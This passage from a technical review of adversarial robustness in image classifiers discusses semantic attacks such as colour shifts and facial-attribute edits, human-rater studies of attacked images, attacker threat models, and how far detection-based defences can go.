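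A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusually difficult, though attacked images are also difficult.

General-purpose AI models have also served as raters. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images that had fooled their classifier. Their figures imply that the three human raters averaged about 64%. A current model may do better than GPT-4, but the tester would still have to check its answers against people's answers on the same kind of images.

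### Visible changes that keep the class

The argument for deflection assumes that an attacker who can't make invisible changes has to make the input look like the target class. An attacker may instead change something that people notice but consider irrelevant, such as colour.

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) defines a semantic adversarial example as an altered image that people label the same as before but the classifier labels differently, however large the change. The attack represents each pixel by its hue, saturation (how colourful it is) and brightness. It shifts all the hues by one random amount and all the saturations by another, and leaves the brightness unchanged. For example, a red car can become a green car of the same shape. The attack tries up to 1,000 such shifts, starting with small changes in saturation.

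On CIFAR-10 this reduced the accuracy of a standard network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and the first random shift was enough to fool it on more than 14% of images. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training a network on colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other changes of this kind. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on people's known tendency to name objects by shape and did not run a human test, so a few of the images may have become hard to recognise.

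*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) alters attributes of faces, such as glasses, age or hair colour. A generator *G* takes a photograph *x* and a list of numbers *a* that control these attributes. The attacker changes only *a*, following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to *a*, and *G* produces the pixels. In one example, adding glasses to a woman's face makes a gender classifier output "male". The attack was more effective when the attacker controlled more attributes.

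In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns. They were more than 93% accurate at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks often fell sharply even at the easy level.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, bent, moved and rescaled handwritten digits. All the altered digits fooled an adversarially trained network, and five people gave 92.6% of them their original label. The method keeps only images that succeed, which inflates the 100% success rate. But PGD, when adjusted to preserve the digits about as well, fooled the same network only 25.3% of the time.

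For photographs, Zhang and colleagues showed people an original and its altered copy and asked them to pick the edited one. People were wrong 25% to 31% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the edits were often noticeable. Unlike the question about digits, this test measures whether a change is perceptible rather than whether it is meaningful.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) formally define a successful attack by two separate requirements. People's most common label for the image must stay the same, and their average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance of the rating for real photographs. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use image generators on 346 people, and none of the six met the second requirement.

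Most deflection claims don't cover these attacks, because a colour shift can exceed the pixel budget many times over. None of these experiments included a similarity-based detector, so we don't know whether one would reject the green car as unfamiliar. A designer who claims that attackers must draw the target class would have to test colour shifts, bent shapes and altered attributes as well as small pixel changes.

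### Which attackers need to stay unseen

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports that a search found no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes indistinguishable. Attackers often benefit from subtle changes, which can give them deniability or more time before someone notices. But if an invisible change doesn't work, they can make a visible one or start from a different image.

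An attacker who posts a banned picture wants other people to recognise it but can accept grain or odd colours, so a defence that only forces visible changes doesn't stop this attacker. Deflection stops the attacker because the picture no longer shows what they wanted to share. In the worked example, this attacker succeeds with the 50 images that keep their original class.

Someone who tampers with a road sign to make cars misread it needs the sign to keep its meaning for drivers, and would prefer that it not look altered. Visible noise would hinder this attacker but might not stop them, since drivers are used to dirty and faded signs.

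Other attackers only need the classifier to output the label they want. A forger who wants a cheque-reading system to read a 1 as a 7 can turn the 1 into a 7 with a pen. Deflection doesn't prevent this, and all 200 accepted images would be successes for the forger. The defence still works as designed, since no image classifier can recover the original digit from the altered image, but the bank needs another safeguard.

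### Small changes can alter what people see

Perturbation budgets are based on the assumption that a small change does not alter the true class. Gaziv and colleagues tested this on 224 by 224 pixel photographs, with changes of Euclidean length up to 30. Spread evenly, the largest change would shift each colour value by about 20 out of 255, and it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random noise of that size rarely affects what people see.

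In one study, researchers changed images by attacking networks, then asked people to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. Attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's choices. When untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained network made changes of length 30, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. There was no "cannot tell" button, so some of those answers were probably guesses by people who saw nothing clear.

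The targeted attacks are more informative, because guessing would produce the target category only about 11% of the time. People chose it 60% of the time. Blending in a real photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

In one version of the experiment, which resembles a feature-matching attack, Gaziv and colleagues moved an image's representation in the robust network towards the average representation of a category the network had not learned to label. People often saw that category in the resulting image, though less often than in the main experiment. This is direct evidence that matching a robust network's representation can force a change that people recognise. It doesn't show that the change is always necessary, because the attack could use the whole budget and did not search for images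 that fool the network without affecting people.

The budget was also larger than in most robustness tests. On photographs of this size, the common ImageNet limit of 4/255 keeps the Euclidean length of a change to about 6 or less. People began choosing the target class more than 10% of the time at a length of about 9. So at the usual ImageNet budget, most accepted attacks probably still show their original class, and a designer would need good evidence to call them deflected.

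The CIFAR-10 results of Bartoldson and colleagues suggest a limit on how well any defence can do at 8/255. Their raters were about 25% less accurate on the images that fooled the classifier than on the clean versions. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the full set would be 90.5%. The team's projections for ever larger networks and datasets level off near that figure.

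The best classifier's 73.7% should therefore be compared with the figure for people, about 90%, rather than with 100%. The 90% is only a rough guide, because it comes from three raters and from attacks on one network. It may also be too high, since the attacks were not designed to fool people.

A system that can reject inputs could score higher, because robust accuracy with detection counts rejecting an attacked image as a success. Of the 727 images that had lost their recognisable class, about 284 were given the same wrong label by most people as by the classifier. Most of the others were unclear. A system that judged images as people do would reject the unclear ones and accept the 284 under their new labels. The usual count would treat those 284 as failures, so the system would score about 97% if it made no other errors. Rejecting 5% of clean images would lower that to between 92% and 95%.

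A designer who reports a higher score on the same images should check how the system handles those 284. To avoid failing on them, it has to reject them or give them labels that most people would consider wrong. If it rejects them, it may also reject ordinary photographs that look much like them.
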